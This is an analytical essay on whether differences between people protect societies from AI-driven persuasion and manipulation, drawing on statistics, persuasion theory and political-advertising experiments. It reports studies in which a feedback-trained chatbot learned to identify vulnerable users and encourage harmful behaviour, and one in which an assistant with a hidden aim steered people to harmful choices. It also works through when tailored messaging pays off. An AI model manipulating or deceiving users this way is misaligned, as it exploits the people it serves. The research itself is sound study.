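# Do Differences Between People Protect Societies from AI Manipulation?

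## The question and the terms it uses

People differ in how easily others can persuade them, mislead them or draw them into habits they would rather not have. They also differ in what works on them, so a warning about crime can frighten one voter and bore another. These differences may protect a society, because a manipulator who sends everyone the same message will fail to influence many of them. AI systems that adjust their words to each reader may remove that protection. Researchers in psychology, statistics and political science have tested parts of both claims.

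Suppose a foreign government places an advert in a major newspaper attacking a candidate for past vulgar behaviour, and a million people see it. Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors*, use a hypothetical of this kind to show why such an advert affects some readers less than others. Some readers do not care about politics. Others do, but they do not mind the behaviour or do not find it vulgar. Others mind it, but a different message would have moved them more. Only the remaining readers care a great deal and change their opinion of the candidate.

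Unlike the advert, a chatbot can talk to each of the million people separately. It can ask what a reader cares about, drop the vulgarity when it isn't working, and turn to hospitals or taxes. Campaigns already use a modest version. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, by the group's own count, just over 10,000 people replied. Deseret News (2026) adds that those conversations took place in less than three weeks. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, another vendor says it sent two and a half million texts in 2026 and held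 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. So the software can hold thousands of conversations at once, but about 99 in 100 people who got a text in Wisconsin didn't reply.

### Persuasion, manipulation and compulsion

Persuasion is the widest of the terms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) also requires that the person be able to resist, at least in theory, which rules out threats of violence. A doctor who shows a smoker the mortality figures and a salesman who invents a deadline are both persuading.

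The salesman is also manipulating. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, not by giving them reasons they can inspect. Other writers define these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for influence that works by giving reasons, while Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also uses it for deception, hijacking attention and building relationships. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influence its target does not fully notice or understand. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), there is no consensus definition, and the possible ones depend on four factors (incentives, intent, covertness and harm). A definition that requires intent excludes a recommendation system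 that has learned to exploit its users without anyone having planned it.

In practice, the two kinds of influence are mixed. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Experiments rarely separate the two. Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have been swayed by good reasons, bad ones or both. They also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing minds. Most of the evidence on AI influence is therefore about persuasion in general and bears only indirectly on manipulation.

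A persuasive technology is a product or system designed to change what its users think or do. The psychologist B. J. Fogg's older definition, quoted in *Do Persuasive Designs Make Smartphones More Addictive?* (2021), excludes coercion and deception, but this broader one does not rule them out. Many persuasive technologies have benign purposes. *Reflective Computing* (2026) lists systems that promote exercise, save water or use twinkling lights to draw people to the stairs, as well as BinCam, which posted photographs of household waste on social media. Even in these systems, the designer chooses the target behaviour, and in 11 of the 20 systems the paper examined, the system also sets the pace.

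Compulsive use is use that a person continues against their own wishes or despite harm to themselves. Long hours alone do not make use compulsive, since a nurse may spend ten hours a day on a hospital's messaging system as part of the job. A student is watching videos compulsively if they mean to watch one at midnight, are still watching at three, and repeat this every night of an exam week. Compulsive use belongs with persuasion because a product can change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. The student may agree that the videos are a waste of time and still keep watching.

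How far a system goes in any of these directions depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how hard it searches for whatever produces the response it is rewarded for. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the term similarly, for how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator. It reviews earlier work in which increasing the pressure widened the gap between the measured score and the quality it stands for. An editor who picks one advert by taste applies very little pressure, while a campaign that shows rival versions to small samples and keeps the winner applies more. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings can apply a great deal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, these users told a chatbot therapist about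 temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had given the vulnerable users background descriptions that implied gullibility, so the cues were probably plainer than those most real people give.

### Targeting and tailoring

"Personalization" covers two decisions. Targeting is choosing whom to address, and tailoring is choosing what to say to each person. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of targeting without tailoring, in which the Green Party picks an Amsterdam neighbourhood where turnout was low but the Green vote high, and sends everyone who lives there the same message. If the party also skips residents who never vote, then writes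 to some about cheap solar panels and to others about cars in the city centre, it does both, which the paper calls micro-targeting. The Dutch party DENK used SIM cards as a shortcut for choosing its audience. It advertised to people whose phones used a SIM card for cheap calls outside the European Union, most of them immigrants.

A chatbot can tailor its messages without targeting anyone, because it can adjust to each person during the conversation without having information about them beforehand. El-Sayed and colleagues count this real-time adjustment among the features that distinguish generative AI from earlier means of persuasion. In the Wisconsin example, the group targeted undecided voters, and the assistant then tailored its answers to what each voter asked.

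Targeting is useful when some people are easier to influence than others whatever the message (a level difference), while tailoring is useful only when different messages work best on different people (a pattern difference). Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, though public debate about micro-targeting often conflates them.

### How researchers measure susceptibility

Susceptibility is how much an attempt at influence changes a person's belief, choice or behaviour, compared with no attempt. It depends on the kind of attempt as well as the person. For example, *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in computer security, describes senior employees who were less susceptible than middle-level colleagues to messages that invoked authority, but not to messages that invoked urgency.

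The comparison with no attempt causes the trouble. Write Y(1) for a person's opinion after seeing a message and Y(0) for the opinion the same person would have held at the same moment without it. The effect on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0)

and one of the two terms is always missing, because nobody both sees and does not see the message. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase that *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (2020) traces to Holland's work of 1986. The definition also assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Vaccination breaks that assumption, since my risk depends on whether you had the jab, and so does any message that people pass on to their friends.

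A randomized experiment gets round the missing term for groups. If chance decides who sees the message, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation, and rate it again. Some talked to a persuader and some had a neutral chat about a non-political topic. Ordinary crowd workers, acting as persuaders, produced an average effect of 4.7 percentage points. (AI systems did better than even champion debaters.)

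Such figures depend partly on the choice of control group. Hackenburg and colleagues' control group heard no argument, while Akbulut and colleagues' read information cards that favoured one side, so the same chatbot would look less persuasive in the second design.

An average effect of 5 points could mean that everybody moved 5 points, that one person in ten moved 50 and the rest did not move, or that 60% moved 15 points towards the message and 40% moved 10 points away from it. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents sets of graphs that share the same average effect but have different patterns of individual effects. In its medical example, a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points may save 250 patients in every thousand, or it may save 350 and kill 100. Whether differences protect a society depends on this pattern, which the average does not reveal.

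One of the two ways researchers can study the pattern is to estimate the average effect separately in different groups and compare the results. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either a neutral AI assistant or one with a hidden aim, and asked them to choose between ways of handling financial or emotional problems. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one, a large average effect. The evidence about who was most susceptible is much weaker. In the financial scenarios, lower self-esteem was associated with harmful switches (p = 0.03), but the links with unemployment (p = 0.08) and trust in AI (p = 0.09) did not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. With two domains and three versions of the assistant, each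 combination had only about 40 people.

The other way is to measure the same person repeatedly, giving some messages and withholding others, and average over the occasions. This comes closest to measuring an effect on an individual, but earlier messages affect how people respond to later ones. Gelman and colleagues say that because of such order effects, even these designs do not reveal individual effects directly. Sabour and colleagues saw a hint of an order effect in their emotional scenarios, where harmful switches became somewhat more common as participants worked through the tasks (p = 0.06).

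Comparing an effect between groups takes far more participants than estimating the average effect. Suppose an experiment has N participants, half of whom see the message, and the standard deviation of their opinions is σ. The standard error of the average effect, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2σ/√N. If the participants are split into two equal groups and the effect is estimated in each, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is 4σ/√N. This is twice as large, so matching the original precision takes four times as many people. If the difference is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes four times as many again. This is one way to arrive at the warning from Gelman and colleagues that detecting such a difference can take 16 times the sample. An experiment that needed 1,000 people to detect the average effect would then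 need 16,000 to tell whether, say, old and young people respond differently.

Small samples also produce apparent differences that aren't real. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference even when none exists (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) cautions against this kind of search. *Adaptive Experiments Toward Learning Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2023) describes a related problem, the winner's curse, in which picking out the most striking subgroup after the fact tends to exaggerate even a real difference. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 separate estimates of how well individual humans persuaded, and three were nominally better than the AI. Chance alone would have produced about 16, so those three estimates don't show that some people persuade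 better than the AI.

### The argument and the replies to it

The case that AI removes a natural protection rests on five premises, each of which leans on the ones before it.

1. People differ in how others can influence them.
2. One approach aimed at everyone therefore fails on many.
3. A varied society therefore moves less than a uniform one would.
4. AI can find each person's weak spot, the appeal, topic or moment at which that person is easiest to influence, and tailor its approach to it.
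5. Personalization therefore removes the protection.

The protection in premise 3, called the buffer, is the reduction in total influence or harm that comes from people being different, compared with a population of similar people. Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks, because the newspaper advert fails on many readers in a mixed population but would fail on all of them in a uniform population that did not mind vulgarity. Premise 5 also has a gap, because knowing a person's weak spot helps only if a message written for it works better than the best message written for everybody.

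Few studies directly test the whole chain, but *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) comes close. In its simulation, a neutral language model swayed opinion more in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, and models personalized to each member's profile had the largest effect in both. The result fits the argument, though the paper presents the contrast between similar and mixed groups as a hypothesis for others to test. It also suggests that members of mixed groups resisted because they were already hearing other views from their contacts. If so, the protection would come from talking to different people rather than from being hard to reach with one message.

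Critics can reply in three ways. They can argue that people respond to messages much alike, so variety offers little protection and gives AI little to exploit. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites work suggesting that micro-targeted messages rarely do better than sending everyone the single most persuasive message. Critics can also accept that people differ but argue that the differences concentrate harm on a few, like the 2% whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out, so that a small average hides serious damage. Finally, they can agree that societies are hard to manipulate but credit something other than diversity, such as scarce attention. Simon argues that being persuasive is the easy part for AI systems, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view the person already holds is harder still. On that account, most of the Wisconsin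 voters who received a text were safe because they never wrote back, and a chatbot can't tailor its answers to them until they do.

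## When a varied population is harder to persuade

Premise 2 is that a message shown to everyone, such as a newspaper advert, fails on many of the people who see it. We can use simple algebra to calculate how much persuasive effect a sender loses by using one message for everyone. This loss depends on pattern differences, and level differences alone do not increase it.

Let t(i,m) be the effect of message m on person i, in points of opinion. A sender who must use one message for everybody picks the message with the highest average effect and achieves

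V(one) = max over m of [average over i of t(i,m)]

A sender who can give each person whatever works best on that person achieves

V(tailored) = average over i of [max over m of t(i,m)]

The formulas differ only in the order of averaging and maximizing, but V(tailored) is always at least as large as V(one). If m* is the best single message, then t(i,m*) is at most person i's maximum over all messages, because m* is one of those messages. Averaging over everyone preserves the inequality. The difference, V(tailored) − V(one), is the tailoring gap, and it is zero when one message is best for everyone.

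Tailoring adverts to individuals can gain nothing even if people differ enormously. Suppose a weak advert moves one voter 1 point and a strong one moves them 2, while the same adverts move another voter 20 and 40 points. The second voter is twenty times as easy to influence, but the strong advert works better on both.

The tailoring gap also equals the buffer when the varied population is compared with one made up of copies of a single member drawn at random. The sender would give the copies their favourite message, and the result, averaged over all possible draws, would be V(tailored). By this measure, perfect tailoring removes all the protection that variety gives, and where people differ only in level there is no protection to remove. But if the comparison is with a uniform population in which everyone has the average response to each message, the sender achieves exactly V(one) there,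 and variety protects nobody.

Statisticians make nearly the same distinction between kinds of difference. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) distinguishes a quantitative interaction, in which a treatment's effect varies in size but not in direction, from a qualitative interaction, in which the treatment benefits one subgroup and harms another. If the "treatment" is switching from message A to message B, a qualitative interaction is a pattern difference, because the switch persuades some people more and others less. Education researchers have long been interested in qualitative interactions because some of them believe that different learners benefit from different styles of teaching.

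Pattern differences are also the harder kind to find. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) applies both tests to a comparison of HIV drugs. There was modest evidence that the size of the benefit varied with patients' weight (p = 0.017), though a test of several characteristics together found nothing significant (p = 0.285). There was no sign that any characteristic changed which treatment was better. The paper calls this unsurprising, because such differences are hard to detect without a very strong signal. So a persuasion experiment that finds no pattern differences may have been too small to detect them.

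### Tailoring by guesswork

Suppose message A moves half of a population 10 points and message B moves them 2 points, while the other half responds the opposite way. Sending either message to everyone moves people an average of 6 points. Sending each half the message that moves them more raises the average to 10 points, a gain of 4.

Real senders have to guess who belongs to which half. If they guess right for a share q of people, the average effect is

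10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q

A sender who guesses by tossing a coin (q = 0.5) gets 6 points, the same as with one message. A sender who guesses less accurately than that would do better not to tailor.

A general message C that moves everyone 8 points would cut the advantage of perfect tailoring from 4 points to 2, even though each person would be moved more by the message that suits them. Tailoring based on guesses beats C only if 2 + 8q is greater than 8, which requires q to exceed 0.75. At 90% accuracy, which would be very good for guesses about a stranger's mind, the gain over C is 1.2 points.

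A careful sender would tailor messages to people whose type is at least 75% certain and send C to everyone else. If the sender knew the types of a fifth of the population and had no idea about the rest, this would yield 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 points. Tailoring every message, and guessing at random for the uncertain four-fifths, would yield only 6.8. A system that can identify which of its guesses are unreliable is therefore more dangerous than its overall accuracy suggests.

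Better information about people helps a sender only when it changes which message they get. If the sender already knows that message A suits a voter best, learning that it will move her 12 points rather than 10 won't change which message she gets. Chen and Xie (2022), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects versus building individualized treatment rules*, reach the same conclusion about medicine, where a better estimate of how patients differ may not produce a better rule for treating them.

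Messages can also backfire. Suppose the wrong choice between A and B pushes a person 6 points away from the sender's position. Sending A to everyone then yields only 2 points, because the losses in one half cancel most of the gains in the other. Guessing yields 10q − 6(1 − q), or 16q − 6.

| Share of people guessed right | Average effect if the wrong message yields +2 | Average effect if the wrong message yields −6 | Message C |
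|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Backfiring raises the accuracy needed to beat C from 75% to 87.5%. In general, if the right message yields r, the wrong one w and the general one c, tailoring pays when

q > (c − w) / (r − w)

The formula explains why a population can be hard to exploit even when its members differ a lot. Guessing is unattractive if a general message works fairly well, or if a wrong guess would seriously set the manipulator back.

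Political appeals have shown both features. In October 2010, Hersh and Schaffner asked 2,500 Americans about a congressional candidate named Williams, randomly described as a Republican or a Democrat (*When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, 2011). Williams promised to work hard for one of four groups, also chosen at random. The promise to help the middle class corresponds to message C, since most Americans place themselves somewhere in that class. Average support for Williams after that promise was close to the midpoint of a 100-point scale, compared with about 30 after most of the narrower promises. The exception was the promise to religious conservatives, after which support averaged 40.5 for a Republican Williams and 23.4 for a Democratic one.

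Narrow promises scored low partly because people outside the group tended to penalize the candidate. More surprisingly, narrow promises did little better than the general one even inside the group, except when a Republican addressed religious conservatives. The evidence for this is weak for union members and Latinos. Each made up about 7% of the sample, or around 175 people spread over eight versions of the question, and about a third of all respondents answered "not sure" and were excluded from the analysis. Hersh and Schaffner's later article, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), concluded that voters who receive an appeal meant for someone else punish the candidate enough to erase the gains from targeting.

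### Finding the few who respond

Targeting can still help a sender when people differ in how easily they are persuaded. Suppose 5 people in 100 would each move 40 points, the other 95 would not move at all, and the sender can send only five messages. A message sent at random has a 5% chance of reaching someone responsive, so it yields 2 points on average, and five yield 10. Sending one to each of the five responsive people yields 200.

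The advantage disappears if the sender can write to all 100, because that also yields 200. *A threshold-free summary index for quantifying the capacity of covariates* (2019), which is about choosing patients for treatment, makes the general point that knowledge about individuals is irrelevant when everyone gets the same treatment. It measures the value of such knowledge using a hypothetical doctor who can treat only one of two randomly chosen patients, whose benefits are B1 and B2. Choosing blindly yields E(B), the average benefit, while choosing the patient who will benefit more yields E[max(B1,B2)]. In the example of the 100 people, E(B) is 2 points and E[max(B1,B2)] is about 3.9, because there is a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) that at least one of the two is responsive.

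Targeting matters most when contact is expensive, as when a campaign pays people to knock on doors. A sender with a cheap texting service can reach the few responsive people by texting everybody. The sender might still prefer to leave out people who are unlikely to respond, since each extra recipient could complain to a journalist.

An average increase in spending that would be harmless if spread evenly can also do harm when it is concentrated in a few people. Suppose a game gets 100 players to spend an extra £200 a week between them. If each player spends £2 more, probably nobody suffers. If five players spend the same £200, at £40 each, all five may fall behind with the rent. The even spread would be worse if harm began at £1 a week, because it would then harm all 100 players instead of five. For compulsive spending a higher threshold seems more realistic, since most people can absorb an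 extra £2 a week. With that higher threshold, the differences between players expose five of them to harm and protect nobody, because the other 95 would have been fine anyway.

### Private signals and public ones

Economists have a theory of persuasion that reaches a similar result about tailoring, but it assumes that people reason perfectly about the evidence they get. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30 in every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone, and with complete evidence she convicts the 30 who are guilty.

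The prosecutor can do better by choosing the right investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way, but acquitting them would not make her verdicts more accurate. The example relies on commitment, meaning the prosecutor chooses the investigation in advance and can't distort or hide its findings.

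A sender with many receivers can send one public signal or give each receiver a private one. If the sender can commit, private signals do at least as well. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, describe a public signal as a special type of private scheme in which everyone receives the same thing. A sender with private channels can therefore always copy the best public signal, and may find something better. As with V(tailored), a wider set of options yields at least as high a maximum.

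Private signals sometimes persuade no better than public ones. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, give the exact condition under which a public signal is optimal. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) has an example with two markets and a public provider of, say, housing or transport. The provider loses money when demand is small but positive, so it wants demand to be either substantial or zero. In this case, it can do no better with private signals than with public ones.

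An advantage for private signals also doesn't prove that the receivers differ. In an example from Dughmi and Xu, the receivers are identical. Suppose that a manager needs at least one of nine investors to back a project, that the project is good with probability 1/10, and that each investor will join if the odds that it is good are at least even. If the project is good, the manager recommends it to all nine. If it is bad, the manager recommends it to one investor chosen at random. An investor who gets a recommendation is then equally likely to be looking at a good project or a bad one, and so joins.

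- The project is good and I got a recommendation: 1/10.
- The project is bad and I got a recommendation: 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10.

The odds are even, so the investor joins, and the manager always finds a backer. With a public signal, all nine investors hold the same belief and join or refuse together, so the manager succeeds at most 20% of the time. The fivefold gain comes from keeping the investors from knowing one another's advice. In the t(i,m) calculation, a population of identical people has no tailoring gap because the sender's success is a simple average of separate effects.

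Elections depend on majorities rather than averages, so variety can make voters easier to persuade even when they all receive the same information. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses a politician who designs a public experiment so that each result wins over a different majority. In a simple version, three towns vote on whether to build a hospital in one of them. The town that gets it gains £150 per resident, and each of the others loses £100 per resident. While voters don't know the site, every resident expects to lose about £17, so all three towns would vote no. The politician then truthfully names one town that will not get the hospital. Residents of the other two now have an even chance of getting it and an expected gain of £25, so the proposal passes by two towns to one.

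This works every time, and on average it leaves every town worse off. If all the voters had lived in one town, the politician could have won at most five times in six with truthful evidence, because voters need to think the chance of getting the hospital is at least 40%, and it starts at a third. Alonso and Câmara find that a politician can leave every voter worse off even when the voters' preferences are closely aligned.

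*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) studies the opposite situation, in which variety protects an electorate from public messages but exposes it to private ones. Policies lie on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the current policy is 0. A challenger needs the votes of left voters, whose ideal policy is −0.2, and right voters, whose ideal is 0.4. No public message can win both groups, because voters who hear the same message share a belief about the challenger's policy, and they can't expect it to be both left and right of the current one.

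The challenger can privately give the groups different truthful evidence. If the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, the challenger tells left voters exactly that, but tells right voters only that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Each statement is just favourable enough to persuade its audience. When all policies are equally likely, the challenger wins 30% of the time. If the right voters' ideal moves out to 0.5, this rises to 33.96%, because weaker evidence is enough to persuade people who dislike the current policy more.

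Private advertising has this effect only in elections where winning requires voters with opposing preferences. The model also assumes that people vote for the candidate they prefer, without considering what it would mean for their vote to be decisive. According to Titova, voters who did consider this would undo the effect.

The advantage of private signals also depends on people having some reason to believe them. Titova notes that senders typically do better in public when their claims can't be verified and they haven't committed to anything. If a candidate can privately promise anything to anyone, rational voters have little reason to trust those promises. A public promise to farmers is more believable because it could lose the candidate support among taxpayers. This part of the theory doesn't cover people who trust a chatbot more than they should.

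### When people compare notes

A sender who tells people different things risks losing influence over them if they talk to one another. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a seller who knows whether a product is good and privately advises three buyers. The first buyer will follow the seller's recommendation even if the seller recommends every bad product. The second will follow it only if the seller recommends bad products at most half as often as good ones, and the third only if the seller does so at most a thousandth as often.

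The seller's best plan is to recommend a good product to all three buyers. Under this plan, the seller recommends a bad product to the first buyer alone half the time, to the first two almost all the rest of the time, and to all three once in a thousand times. If each sale brings in 1, a bad product earns the seller about 0.9 on average after costs. Now suppose the third buyer tells the other two that the seller advised her against the product. They know that the seller always recommends good products to her, so they conclude that this one is bad. The seller's average from a bad product falls to 0.002.

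A seller who expects gossip can advise some buyers at random against good products too, so that a single negative message doesn't prove a product is bad. In the example, this preserves about 0.22 whichever buyer talks. If instead one buyer chosen at random will talk, the seller can give up on the sceptic and always advise her against buying, so that the advice she gets carries no information. This preserves about two-thirds of the original payoff. A seller who plans for leaks therefore does at least as well as with public persuasion, but not as well as with private persuasion.

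The number of leaks needed to remove the private advantage depends on what the sender wants. In the worst cases for the sender, it grows only with the logarithm of the audience size, so it is about twice as large for an audience of a million as for an audience of a thousand. This is encouraging for a varied society, because a few people comparing the messages they receive could protect many others. Such contact may also have protected the mixed groups simulated in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*.

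Titova's remedy is to publish every advert sent during a campaign, so that all voters have the same information. This is practical for adverts but would be much harder for private chatbot conversations, since each one is different and may contain things the voter would not want published.

### When people suspect the sender

People can also take a sender's motives into account. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, consider a product with two features, each worth between 0 and 1 to a given customer, with all values equally likely. The seller can show only one feature. A seller who knows nothing about the customer picks one at random, while a seller who has studied the customer shows the one the customer will value more.

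Suppose the customer sees a feature worth 0.6. An unwary customer assumes the hidden feature is average and values the product at 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A wary customer realizes the hidden feature must be worth less than 0.6, estimates it at 0.3 on average, and values the product at 0.9. In general, if u is the value of the feature shown, unwary customers expect the product to be worth u + 0.5 and wary ones expect 1.5u.

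Wary customers can leave the seller worse off than if the seller had never collected the data. Suppose the customer has an alternative worth 0.6. A randomly chosen feature then makes a sale 90% of the time. Showing the better feature raises this to 99% with unwary customers but lowers it to 84% with wary ones. If the alternative is worth 1, a random feature makes a sale 50% of the time, and the better feature raises this to 75% with unwary customers and about 56% with wary ones, so the seller gains even from customers who know the feature was selected. The judge in the prosecutor's example also knew what the prosecutor was doing, and she still convicted 30 innocent people.

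Sellers who lose from customers' wariness can't easily stop collecting data, because whenever customers believe that a seller doesn't collect it, that seller gains by doing so secretly. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a law requiring consent could help such sellers keep a promise not to collect data. They also find that wary customers often benefit from selective disclosure, because they learn something about both features from seeing one.

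A chatbot might avoid the need for secret data by asking people about themselves. *Persuasion Of A Privately Informed Receiver* (2016) studies a sender trying to persuade a receiver who has private information and chooses between two actions. In the class of cases it covers, adjusting the evidence to what receivers report about themselves gives the sender no advantage over using a single experiment for everyone. A receiver who understands the arrangement will give whatever answer brings the most useful evidence. The result depends on people choosing their answers this way, which they may not do when telling an assistant about their money worries.

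## How much people differ in response to arguments, advertisements and chatbots

The voters in the examples above were made to differ enough for the arithmetic to work, and real people may differ less. Social scientists have repeatedly found that persuasive messages have small average effects. Many have suspected that large effects in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, because an advert that wins over one viewer annoys another. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this idea during the 2016 US presidential election and found little support for it.

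### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign adverts

The researchers tested 49 adverts in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, over 29 weeks from March to Election Day. Each week, they randomly assigned participants to watch either campaign adverts or a car insurance advert. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. On average, an advert moved ratings 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from no effect.

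The adverts had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and on people inside and outside the battleground states. When the researchers tested the same advert in different weeks, it worked about equally well each time. Adverts from the general election did 0.12 points better than those from the primaries, but that difference could be due to chance.

Across all these experiments, the results varied no more than would be expected by chance. A single experiment could have given a more dramatic picture. One result in early May suggested that an advert had backfired by nearly half a point, and one in October suggested that another had the intended effect, by more than half a point. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, theorists might have tried to explain what made those adverts special.

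The remaining differences are small relative to the rating scale but large relative to the average effect. After allowing for chance, Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments. When they divided viewers by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the standard deviation rose to 0.15, three times the average effect. Most effects would then lie between about −0.25 and 0.35 points. The upper figure is less than a tenth of the scale's range, so even the most responsive groups barely changed their view of a candidate. But it is also seven times the average, so a campaign that could reliably find such combinations of advert and audience would gain a lot.

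It is not clear that such combinations exist. A formal test detected differences between groups in candidate ratings (p = 0.0002) but not in voting intentions (p = 0.96). The groups were also small, since dividing a weekly sample of 1,000 people among four viewing conditions and six groups leaves about 40 people per group in each condition. That is too few to estimate even the chance error reliably.

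One difference did fit an existing theory. Democrats moved 0.11 points in response to pro-Democratic adverts and not at all, or slightly the wrong way, in response to pro-Republican ones. Republicans moved about 0.04 points in response to either. This gives a campaign no reason to tailor its adverts, even though it looks like a pattern difference, because Hillary Clinton's team would not send anyone an advert for Donald Trump. For her team, it is a level difference, because Democrats may respond more than Republicans to the team's adverts.

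The experiments don't show whether psychological differences affect how people respond to adverts. Coppock and colleagues spent their budget on many short surveys, so they didn't measure personality, interest in politics, or need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard). They also measured only the effect of one more advert in a campaign where hundreds of thousands of adverts aired.

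### Parallel persuasion and its critics

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) similarly argues that information about policy moves nearly everyone's views at least a little in the direction it supports. An argument for immigration, for example, raises support by about the same amount among opponents and supporters, so the gap between the two groups stays about the same. In Coppock's 2021 draft of the book, which lists 23 survey experiments, the claim is explicitly about the average effect in each group.

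Coppock's main argument is that unwelcome evidence rarely or never makes people hold their existing views more strongly, and that the studies suggesting otherwise had weak designs. This helps honest persuaders, but it also removes a defence against tailoring. In the earlier example with two messages, tailoring required more accurate guesses when the wrong message could push people away. The finding doesn't cover the narrow promises that Hersh and Schaffner tested, because Coppock sets aside "group cues", which are signals about which groups or parties support something.

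Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). They largely agreed that backfiring is uncommon. John Sides and Eunji Kim doubted that political arguments without group cues are common enough for the result to matter much. Sides also asked how to interpret cases in which Democrats move two or three times as far as Republicans in the same direction. Andrew Little pointed out that the experiments give everyone the same information, but in ordinary life partisans may see different information and so drift apart.

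Two of their objections are about individual differences. Jamie Druckman noted that psychological theories predict different responses depending on people's ability and motivation to think about a message, and that Coppock doesn't explore either. Diana Mutz observed that the same information may be new to some people and familiar to others, or may concern an aspect of the policy that only some of them care about. These differences may not follow party, age or sex, so a comparison of Democrats with Republicans could miss them.

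But a survey can show unequal movement without contradicting Coppock. Suppose an argument raises everyone's private support for a policy by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people tell a pollster they support it if they are above 50. If 20% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans start between 40 and 50, the argument will appear to convert four times as large a share of Democrats as of Republicans, even though everyone moved the same distance. Sides accepted this point but thought the question remained.

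### Measuring susceptibility with questionnaires

Psychologists have looked for differences by asking people about themselves. Much of this work concerns influence strategies, such as citing an authority or saying that most other people have agreed (social proof). Kaptein and Eckles made an early case for tailoring these strategies in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (2012). They argued that people's responses differ enough that a system would do better by learning which strategies work on each person than by always using the one that works best on average. Their claim concerns pattern differences, which comparisons between political parties test poorly.

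The evidence on individual strategies is uneven. The LessWrong forum post *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* rates authority as fairly robust. It cites a synthesis of 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Across all versions, 43.6% of 740 people obeyed. That figure could reflect differences between the versions rather than between people, since a mixture of versions that nearly everyone obeyed and versions that nearly everyone refused could produce it.

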